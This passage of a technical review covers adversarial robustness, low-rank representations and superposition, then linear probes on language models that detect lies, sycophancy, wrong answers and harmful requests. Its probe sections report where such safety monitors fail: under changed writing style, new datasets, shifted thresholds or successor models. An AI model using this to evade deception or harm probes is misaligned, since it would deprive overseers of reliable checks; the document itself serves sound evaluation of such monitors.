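Around the same time, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) tried to make deep networks more robust by restricting them to fewer directions. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, they added a penalty that pushes a layer's representations toward a low-dimensional subspace. During training, a side branch projects each representation onto a limited number of directions, and the penalty grows with the part that the projection loses. A second penalty keeps the representations from shrinking to zero, which would be an easy way to satisfy the first. The network doesn't use the branch to make predictions.

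On CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-50 had an ordinary accuracy of 95.4% with or without the penalty, but its accuracy under attack was much higher with the penalty. The table gives accuracies after 20 attack steps. The last column shows the low-rank network's accuracy against perturbations computed for the ordinary network.

| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary network | Low-rank network, attacked directly | Low-rank network, perturbations from the ordinary one |
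|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The results in the last column give reason to doubt those in the column before it. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as much damage as one who reuses perturbations made for another network. Here the reused perturbations did far more damage, so the direct attack must have missed many small changes that fool the low-rank network. This usually indicates *gradient masking*, where a network's gradients no longer point the attacker toward the boundary even though it is close.

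The results for the smaller ResNet-18 don't have this problem, and the gains were modest. At 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with the penalty on one layer, and to 37.6% with the penalty on two.

Low rank may not have caused even these gains. Sanyal and colleagues also built networks with an explicit bottleneck of the same maximum rank, and these were no more robust than ordinary ones. The ordinary network's final representation already had an effective rank of only about 10, so the penalty on that layer could not reduce it much further.

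In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) examined how adversarial training changes a network's weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, adversarial training made some weight matrices sparser and lower in rank, especially the first. The effect was weaker in a convolutional network for pictures of clothing. When the researchers instead used penalties to make the weights sparse and low-rank, both networks became harder to fool, though less so than with adversarial training. The strongest penalty lowered the clothing network's accuracy on unaltered images from 90.4% to 84.0%.

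They also proved a theorem about linear classifiers that explains one way fewer directions can help. Suppose all the data lie in a subspace. Any part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can use it. For example, a classifier might have weights $(1, 1)$ on two numbers, the second of which is always zero in the data. An attacker who can change each number by up to $\epsilon$ can move the score by up to $2\epsilon$. Setting the second weight to zero halves that maximum change and leaves the score of every ordinary input the same. In general, projecting the weights onto the subspace never reduces robustness to such attacks, provided that it doesn't increase the sum of the absolute weights.

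This classifier becomes more robust when it stops using a direction that contains no evidence, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the claim that relying on a few directions makes decision boundaries fragile.

*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested the claims of Langenberg and colleagues by pushing the rank of the weight matrices up or down late in training. It found that low-rank weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

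### Adversarial training can spread representations out

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), however, report in *The Easy Path to Robustness* that adversarial training spread a network's representation over many more directions. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 12 principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) accounted for 95% of the variance in a ResNet-18's final representation, which has 512 numbers. After adversarial training, it took 143. They conclude that robust networks use more dimensions to represent features.

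That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which shows how widely the representation spreads but not which directions the head uses. After ordinary training, neural collapse may leave little more than the nine directions needed for ten classes. Adversarial examples are harder to fit, so adversarial training may leave images of the same class more scattered. The 143 directions could therefore contain a mix of useful evidence and leftover variation.

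The results are also compatible with those of Langenberg and colleagues, who measured the rank of the weights rather than the spread of the representations. An adversarially trained network might respond to fewer patterns in its first layer and still have a more varied final representation.

High rank has also been associated with a different kind of robustness, to further training. When Zhang and colleagues trained their two modular-addition networks to memorise 500 random examples as well, the low-rank network's accuracy on new additions fell from 100% to about 75%, while the high-rank network's fell only to about 95%. This result provides little evidence about robustness to altered inputs.

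### How much of the input space belongs to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found that the set of all inputs a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence is lower-dimensional in more robust networks. This set includes inputs that look nothing like a photograph. To sample from it, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping at 90%.

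They measured the dimension of these samples by their *participation ratio*. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances of the samples along their principal components, then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4, and a single non-zero variance gives 1. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give $12^2/84 \approx 1.7$. Their effective rank is higher, at 2.3, because the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest variances.

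CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060, while for the real photographs in a class it was about 10. For ImageNet images, which have 150,528 dimensions, it was more than 130,000 for a ResNet-50's class regions and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's regions were just as large, and a region for a string of random letters was about as large as one for "a photo of a bedroom".

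Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples looked like horses, dogs and deer instead of noise.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial vulnerability. A region that extends in almost every direction fills much of the input space, so every image is close to it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random CIFAR-sized image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension increases from near zero to 3,072. In the real networks, the starting noise was also closer to the higher-dimensional regions.

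However, the sampling method may have produced part of this pattern. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly that ratio. If it needs a large change, the samples can become more alike, which would lower the ratio. A network that is easy to fool would therefore get a high participation ratio even if the dimension of its regions had no causal role. The researchers found similar distances when they started from photographs, but that doesn't separate the effect of dimension from that of distance.

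### Why narrow classifiers have high-dimensional class regions

The dimensions of a class region are the directions in which an input can move *without* changing the answer, so these results don't show that using fewer directions makes a network more robust. The consequence described below follows from the definitions and isn't a finding of Salvatore and colleagues.

Suppose a classifier depends on only $k$ of $d$ directions, so that $f(x) = h(Px)$, where $P$ projects onto those $k$ directions. For any change $u$ perpendicular to them, $Pu = 0$ and

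$$f(x+u) = h(Px + Pu) = h(Px) = f(x).$$

If $x$ belongs to a class region, so does $x + u$, as long as every pixel stays within its valid range. The region therefore extends freely in $d-k$ dimensions. If the samples vary equally in all of these dimensions, and no more in any of the other $k$, their participation ratio is at least $d-k$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that used only nine directions, the ratio would be at least 3,063.

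The sampling method would give the same result. Raising the confidence of such a classifier changes the noise only along the $k$ directions it uses, and almost all of the original noise remains. (The measured value of 3,060 doesn't imply that the network used 12 directions, because a limited number of samples also lowers the participation ratio.)

So depending on few directions by itself produces high-dimensional class regions. A region is confined to few dimensions only if the network's confidence falls when an image moves in any of the others, which means the network must respond to those directions too. The more robust networks may therefore depend on more directions than the ordinary ones. This is not certain, because the participation ratio can also fall when samples vary a lot along a few directions and somewhat along the rest.

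The converse is false, because a classifier with a high-dimensional class region doesn't necessarily rely on few features. In the ten-feature example, classifier A used one feature and classifier C made the best possible use of all ten. Both are linear, so each class region is half of the space, and an input can move in nine of the ten dimensions without changing class. We can't tell from the region's dimension whether those nine contain unused evidence.

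Having more free directions does not always make a classifier less robust either. The CIFAR-10 network trained on images without high frequencies was insensitive to those frequencies, but it performed much better on filtered images than the ordinary network did.

### More features than dimensions

"Fewer directions" can also mean that a network has fewer dimensions in which to represent its features. When a representation has more features than dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular. With three feature directions in a plane, for example, at least two aren't perpendicular, so changing one of those two features also changes the network's estimate of the other.

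Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples. They trained linear networks that compress the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ numbers and then compute a score for each class. The correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true label.

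Let $v_i$ be the direction that represents the evidence for class $i$. The trained networks used roughly the same direction to compute that class's score. The most efficient way to raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ is then to change each feature $i$ in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j).$$

If the directions are perpendicular and have equal lengths, the attack raises the evidence for class $k$, lowers the evidence for class $j$ and changes nothing else. By the time the network's prediction changes, the true label has changed too, so the attack hasn't caused an error. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use features unrelated to either class.

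For example, suppose three classes share two dimensions, with $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and an input has one unit of evidence for class 2 and none for the others. The smallest attack raises the evidence for class 1 by 0.31 and for class 3 by 0.13, and lowers the evidence for class 2 by 0.13. Class 2 still has by far the most evidence, at 0.87, but the network's score for class 3 now equals its score for class 2. The attack mostly adds evidence for class 1, because the sum of $v_1$ and $v_2$ points in the direction of $v_3$.

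This attack has length 0.36. If $v_3$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ instead, the smallest attack on the same input has length 0.50 and changes the answer to class 1. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that rank alone doesn't determine how attacks work. Both models have rank 2 and use the same two dimensions, but their features overlap differently.

In the experiments, the attacks that a standard algorithm found closely followed the predicted directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack fell as the researchers added classes:

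| Size of the representation | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could explain some of the decline within each row. But a network with eight classes in two dimensions was right only 11.1% of the time, compared with 87.2% for one with ten classes in five dimensions. So crowding seems to matter more than the number of classes.

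The overlaps can also explain why an attack on one network sometimes works on another. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers before the class scores. The overlaps between class directions strongly predicted how an attack would affect the other classes when the bottleneck had two numbers (a correlation of 0.89), but predicted little when it had ten (0.16). Yet widening the bottleneck from two numbers to ten raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to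 89.1%. In these networks, superposition helped determine which attacks worked, but reducing it did little to improve robustness.

Training without a bottleneck gave a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the overlaps predicted the attacks much better. The researchers suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but being able to predict an attack's side effects better doesn't show that the attack has become easier.

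Stevinson and colleagues also cite earlier work, including Barsbey and colleagues' study of compressibility, that links low-rank weights to greater vulnerability. That work attributes the vulnerability to very large singular values, which make a layer greatly amplify small changes along a few directions.

Superposition may help explain why some results about rank conflict. Representing the same features in fewer dimensions makes them overlap more. Representing fewer features in the same number of dimensions reduces the overlap, and Elimadi found that adversarial training did this in small models. Either change could appear as a lower rank, but they should have opposite effects on robustness.

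### When fewer directions help and when they hurt

The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed can also show when the strong feature is the wrong choice. The table compares a classifier that uses only the strong feature, one that averages the 10,000 weak features, and the best possible classifier for ordinary data, which combines all the features. The accuracies follow from the task's definition.

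| Change to the inputs | Strong feature only | Weak features only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| every feature shifted by 0.06 toward the wrong class | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| worst change with a Euclidean length just over 1 | 0% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| strong feature agrees with the label only 5% of the time | 5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| weak features all become zero | 95% | 50% | 95% |

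The strong feature is the best choice only against the second change. That change is tiny in each feature, but across so many features its total Euclidean length is about 6. An attacker limited to a length just over 1 can reverse the sign of the strong feature, but if the attacker spreads that length over the weak features, each one moves by only about 0.01. Similarly, in the earlier ten-feature example, the classifier that used only the strongest feature had the largest margin when the attacker could change every feature by the same amount, but not when the limit was on the change's Euclidean length.

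The strong feature also has to be stable. If it is a shortcut, the classifier that resists small perturbations fails when the correlation reverses, as the fourth row shows. Adversarial training can't prevent this, because it selects features that are hard for the attacker to change, and a shortcut such as a large background may be one of them. But additional features aren't always more stable. In Marty and colleagues' experiments on dataset size, too much data could lead a network to stop using the digit and rely instead on a cue that works only in the training environments.

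The effect of relying on fewer directions also depends on what evidence the discarded directions contain. A classifier can safely ignore directions in which the data never vary, as in the theorem by Langenberg and colleagues. Ignoring many faint clues that an attacker can reverse together makes the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Ignoring a few strong clues that fail separately removes the fallback that protected classifier C when its strongest feature disappeared.

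## Linear probes on language models: classifiers that read one direction

A linear probe is a small linear classifier that takes a language model's internal representation as input and leaves the model unchanged. It uses only one direction in that representation. Researchers use probes to detect properties that a model's answers may not reveal, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Because probes are simple, we can work out fairly precisely which features they rely on and what happens when those features change.

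### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, build probes for this model in four steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the property. For deception, they took 306 true facts and put each one after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so that the model could still finish the sentence either way.
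2. Run the model on each text and record the vectors at one layer. Use the last token's vector or an average over tokens, which gives one vector $h$ per text. The deception probes read only the tokens of the fact, because the instruction gives away the label.
3. Choose a direction $w$. One method is to subtract the average vector of one class from that of the other, $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. The other is logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ to fit the labels.
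4. Score a new text by $w \cdot h + b$.

The two methods can give very different directions. In the earlier furriness example, the difference of class means would point along $(1, 100)$, while logistic regression would come close to the sensible weights, $(1, 0)$.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

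Like any linear classifier, the probe uses no information from directions perpendicular to $w$. These span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions here and often contain relevant evidence. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a series of probes to recognise several kinds of true statement, removing each probe's direction before training the next. The first five probes, whose directions were all perpendicular to one another, were accurate on every kind of statement.

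In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite. When they removed a single direction, new probes for correct answers did no better than chance in all five models they tested. Both results can be right, because removing the difference between the class means makes those means identical and leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use, while removing the weights of a logistic regression usually leaves part of that difference in place.

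### When two features always coincide

If every lie in a probe's training data is emotional and every true statement is calm, the probe can fit the labels using either feature. Researchers studied this situation in 2026 with 37 binary features of text, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, emotional or neutral, and lying or accurate.

Researchers used one language model to write passages with all four combinations of two features, and another to check the labels. To compare language with code, for example, they trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned the language would group Spanish prose with Spanish code. They did this for 663 pairs of features, correlating each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,326 tests.

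They used two main kinds of classifier, both based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. One kind was a probe that read the model's average representation of a passage, and the other was a fine-tuned copy of the whole model. They measured each contest by the classifier's log-odds in favour of one feature over the other, averaged over the two new combinations. A log-odds of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1.

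A very simple model predicted the results. Give each feature $A$ a strength $S_A$, and the expected outcome of a contest is the difference

$$D(A, B) \approx S_A - S_B.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way. If language beats code by 6 and code beats lying by 4, language should beat lying by 10. To test this, the researchers repeatedly left out one pair, estimated the strengths from the others, and predicted the missing result:

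| | Probes | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on left-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Winning feature predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |

For probes, a feature's strength was close to how far it moves the average representation, and a short calculation explains why. Say that emotional passages differ from neutral ones by $2a$ and lies differ from accurate statements by $2c$. After subtracting the overall average, emotional lies are at $a + c$ and calm truths at $-(a+c)$, so the difference of class means points along $a + c$. An emotional but true passage is at $a - c$, and its score is

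$$(a + c)\cdot(a - c) = \|a\|^2 - \|c\|^2.$$

When the two features disagree, the one with the longer vector determines the classification, whatever the angle between them. With $a = (3, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, an emotional lie scores 10 and an emotional truth scores 8. The probe uses both features, but the weaker one changes the score far too little to change the classification. Their contributions have the same 9-to-1 ratio that logistic regression produced when one feature was three times as large as the other. The calculation is exact only for the difference of class means, though strongly regularised logistic regression comes close to it.

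The weakest features included lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmful advice and a model's references to itself as an AI. The strongest included language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Features visible in almost every word probably did well because the probe averaged over the whole passage. But lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom at every layer, and the ranking for probes was almost the same in four other language models.

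Making the lies more blatant hardly helped. In one test, a passage consisted entirely of blatantly false claims, such as that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier still grouped it with calm truths, at odds of about 270 to 1. Across all the features the researchers could intensify, making the losing feature more extreme moved the probes by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one contest out of 663.

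Fine-tuned models were less predictable than the probes and easier to influence. Intensifying the losing feature moved them by 3.7 on average. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved them toward it, but had almost no effect on the probes. Short inserted strings affected them more than the average representation would suggest, perhaps because a fine-tuned model can learn to detect one telling token. But when two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs gave nearly the same answer for every text and used neither feature.

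Adding one of the missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, let classifiers handle the last combination correctly in 69% of cases. This generally failed when the features differed in strength by more than about 13, mostly for behaviours such as lying.

The researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but they were about 80% confident in the overall account. An AI system carried out most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, but the researchers worried most about the quality of the generated passages. The ranking of features may also not hold for data with many overlapping cues. When the data had six correlated features instead of two, probes and fine-tuned models were less similar in which features they relied on.

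### Testing probes on other datasets

Real training data rarely contain a perfect coincidence, but every dataset has its own habits of topic, style and difficulty that a probe can pick up. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. The table gives results for a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers:

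| Training data | Tested on short answers | Tested on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| the same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| a mixture of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| one other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| one dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, using the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without training, better than the probe under every shift. The long-answer results depend heavily on how one judges correctness. When another language model judged correctness for both training and testing, probes for long medical answers scored 0.69 on their own dataset but 0.31 and 0.46 under two of the shifts.

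Linear probes trained on each test dataset still worked on that dataset, so the representations still contained evidence of correctness. But the relation between the representations and correctness had changed, so a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones in one dataset did not do so in another.

The probe in the table was a small neural network. A linear probe trained by gradient descent was about as robust, but one fitted exactly by least squares was much worse. On a different task, the exact fit scored only 0.05. Its score rose to 0.16 when Stacey and colleagues restricted it to the representation's main directions of variation, presumably because the unrestricted fit had used directions with little variation that matched the training labels by chance. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tries the same remedy for deception, training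 probes only on selected principal components.

Cho and colleagues found an especially clear case of the probe direction changing between datasets. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers. The probes did worse than guessing, with AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The old and new directions were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

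That cosine doesn't fully explain the AUC of 0.18. If the noise is equal in all directions, a perpendicular direction should give an AUC near 0.5, and a cosine of $-0.08$ would lower it only to about 0.43. The old probe must therefore respond fairly consistently to something more common in HaluEval's wrong answers.

Ying and colleagues offer a better measure than the ordinary cosine. For probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, they compute

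$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. This is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Two weight vectors can look very different because they disagree about thousands of directions in which the texts hardly vary, and those disagreements barely affect the scores. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it sounds, since a probe whose scores match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well.

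An ordinary cosine also can't explain why a probe transfers from one task to another but not back, because the cosine between two probes is symmetric. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a sentence-comparison task had an AUC of 0.934 on trivia questions, while the trivia probe had an AUC of only 0.587 on sentence comparison. The covariance of the test data differs between these two tests.

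Probes sometimes transfer well, as nonlinear correctness probes did between two sets of mathematics problems in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026). Transfer also depends on the language model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), linear probes on a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a trivial baseline on new datasets, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

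Many of the failures occur because the probe reads the wrong direction, not because it reads only one. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary falsehoods had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, but a single linear probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training on several datasets raised the average AUC on a held-out dataset from between 0.39 and 0.66 to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five of the eight models. The other three, all small GPT-2 models, barely improved. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, similarly found that deception probes broke down when the writing style changed, but reached about 0.98 on unseen styles after training on varied ones.

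### Style, specialty and exam in medical questions

Moving a probe to a new dataset usually changes the style, the topic and how people wrote the wrong answers together. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tried to separate these changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's description, a clinical note and an informal message.

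The researchers trained probes in four language models, each with two to eight billion parameters, on the textbook versions. The probes' average AUC on new textbook questions was 0.775.

| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| different writing style (register) | 0.10 |
| different exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| different exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

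Mishra and colleagues call the probes largely robust to style. That may be an overstatement, since the change of style removed about a third of the probes' advantage over chance (0.5). Switching to MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions, removed about three quarters of it.

The comparison also slightly understates the harm from a change of style relative to a change of exam, because the researchers picked the best layer for each style but used the layer chosen on textbook questions for the other exams. Other ways of choosing the layer gave falls of 0.08 to 0.16 for style, so a change of style may do as much harm as the move to MMLU-medical, though not as much as the move to MedMCQA.

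Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions to look like MedQA left the AUC at 0.56, so the format of the questions was not the problem. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how MedMCQA's questions were constructed, most plausibly their wrong answers, but they reached this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it directly.

The difference of class means, the simpler way of choosing a direction, lost 0.075 across styles, compared with 0.095 for logistic regression. It was clearly better on clinical notes, the hardest style. Logistic regression may have fitted details specific to textbook prose.

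### How much does a turned direction matter?

A probe's inputs can also shift when the text stays the same but developers replace the language model. Further training rotates the feature directions inside the model, and we can calculate how much this rotation should degrade an unchanged probe.

Suppose both classes have Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction, and their averages are $d'$ standard deviations apart along the best direction. If we draw one text from each class, the difference between their scores has an average of $d'$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

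$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

A probe can tolerate a large turn in the best direction if nothing else changes. If that direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and the probe does not, the gap between the two classes' average scores shrinks from $d'$ to $d'\cos\theta$, while the noise stays the same. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to $d' \approx 1.99$. A turn of 17° lowers the AUC only to 0.91. A turn of 35° reduces $d'$ by 18%, to 1.63, and lowers the AUC to about 0.88, while a turn of 60° lowers it to 0.76.

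Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, such as killing a running Python program and killing a person. Tsatsos trained one probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a distilled model trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model.

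The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 34° in the chat models and by 30° to 35° in the distilled models. Distillation turned directions for unrelated properties by similar amounts. The table gives the results for the distilled models. Its predicted values come from applying the formula to the AUC of a new probe trained on the successor.

| Base model | Turn | AUC on base model | New probe on successor | Old probe, predicted | Old probe, observed |
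|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.83 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.89 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.89 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.93 | 0.942 |

The old probes performed about as well on the chat models as on the base model, with AUC changes between $-0.006$ and $+0.027$.

Part of the explanation is that a direction can turn by gaining a new component while keeping its old one. Suppose the class averages differ by $(1, 0)$ in the base model and by $(1, 0.7)$ in the successor. The direction has turned by 35°, but a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ still separates the averages by the same amount. A new probe could do better by also using the second component. In all eight cases, new probes did score higher on the successors than the original probes had on the base models.

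The old probes also seem to have done better relative to the new ones than the formula predicts. Tsatsos estimates that they kept 88% to 98% of the available separation between the classes in the distilled models, while the formula predicts 82% to 86%. Unequal noise could explain this. If the second number in the example is very noisy, the added difference of 0.7 turns the direction just as far but helps any probe very little, so the old one misses little. A trained probe's weights also needn't point along the difference of class means. Tsatsos suggests that some of the turning was perpendicular to those weights, so it didn't affect the scores.

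The extra robustness could also be partly due to chance. The estimates come from 450 prompts and have wide margins of error. In the chat models, the old probes kept more than predicted in two cases and less in the other two.

Changing the prompts hurt the probes' performance far more than changing the model did. On OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the original probes had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84 on their own base models, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. A classifier that used only the characters of the prompt reached 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts, so they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded dangerous.

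AUC understates the problem when a probe must give a yes-or-no answer. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but some texts cross the decision boundary. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, Tsatsos's probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Mishra and colleagues changed only the writing style and found that the best threshold for one language model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

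## Training classifiers to use more directions, and what it gains

If a classifier fails because it ignores useful evidence, training it to use that evidence should help. Researchers have tried this by training additional models, changing the loss, replacing the head, or training the network to model the whole input. Several of these methods change which features a classifier uses, but the final classifier doesn't always use more of them.

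### Ordinary ensembles and adversarial training

An *ensemble* combines the answers of several models. An easy way to build one is to train the same network from different random starting points. This helped with the coloured patches that Lin and colleagues added to digits. Shah and colleagues found that it works when the features are equally easy to learn. On data made entirely of 5-slabs, with too few examples to prevent overfitting, single networks were about 75% accurate. Different networks had learned different slabs, so combining five raised accuracy by about 15 points, and combining ten raised it by about 20.

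The researchers then trained networks on data with a linear feature that predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time and many 7-slabs that always predicted it correctly. Every network used the linear feature. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because their members made the same mistakes.

Adversarial training had a similar limitation. In one dataset, the classes differed in ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with gaps three times as wide. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand any change with a Euclidean length below about 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand changes up to 0.30. Adversarially trained networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood changes up to 0.25. They combined several 5-slabs but still ignored the 7-slabs. When the training attacks were longer than 0.30, the networks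 did no better than chance.

On the collages of digits and vehicles, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to at least 98%, but the networks still made no use of the vehicle photographs. That may have been appropriate for this attack, which could change every pixel by 0.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 common in attacks on CIFAR-10. A change that large could probably hide the difference between a car and a truck, but a white digit on a black background would still be recognizable.

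Changing the initial weights worked somewhat better. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then replaced a slab it didn't use with a linear feature and continued training. The network began to use the linear feature but still depended partly on the slabs. When they started from an even mixture of the weights learned on 7-slabs and random ones, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

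### Removing directions that a model has already used

Morwani and colleagues tried to force a second model to use different evidence. Their method, OrthoP, has three steps:

1. Train a head as usual, and find the few directions that dominate its first layer.
2. Remove those directions from every input, and train a second head on what remains.
3. Average the two heads' scores.

They proved that, for data that meet the conditions of their main theorem, the second head depends only on the features that the first ignores.

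On real photographs, two heads trained separately in the ordinary way were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99 between their scores within each class. On two-class Imagenette, the second head avoided only 3.9% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. OrthoP raised this to 21.2%, and raised the same figure from 2.9% to 14.5% on Waterbirds and from 6.6% to 11.4% on ten-class Imagenette. Even with OrthoP, the heads still shared most of their mistakes, as one would expect from the high correlations between their scores.

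Even so, when Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the representations, the OrthoP pair was much more robust than a pair of ordinary heads. The two heads' scores are highly correlated on clean images, but the heads use perpendicular directions, and Gaussian noise in perpendicular directions is independent. For example, suppose each head gives a positive example a score of 3, and the noise changes each score with a standard deviation of 3. Each head is then wrong 16% of the time. Averaging two heads that use the same direction doesn't help, because the noise affects both equally. If the noise is independent, averaging reduces its standard deviation to 2.1 and the error rate to 8%.

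This advantage applies only to noise added directly to the representation. Fog changes the pixels, and the encoder may turn that into a change along both heads' directions.

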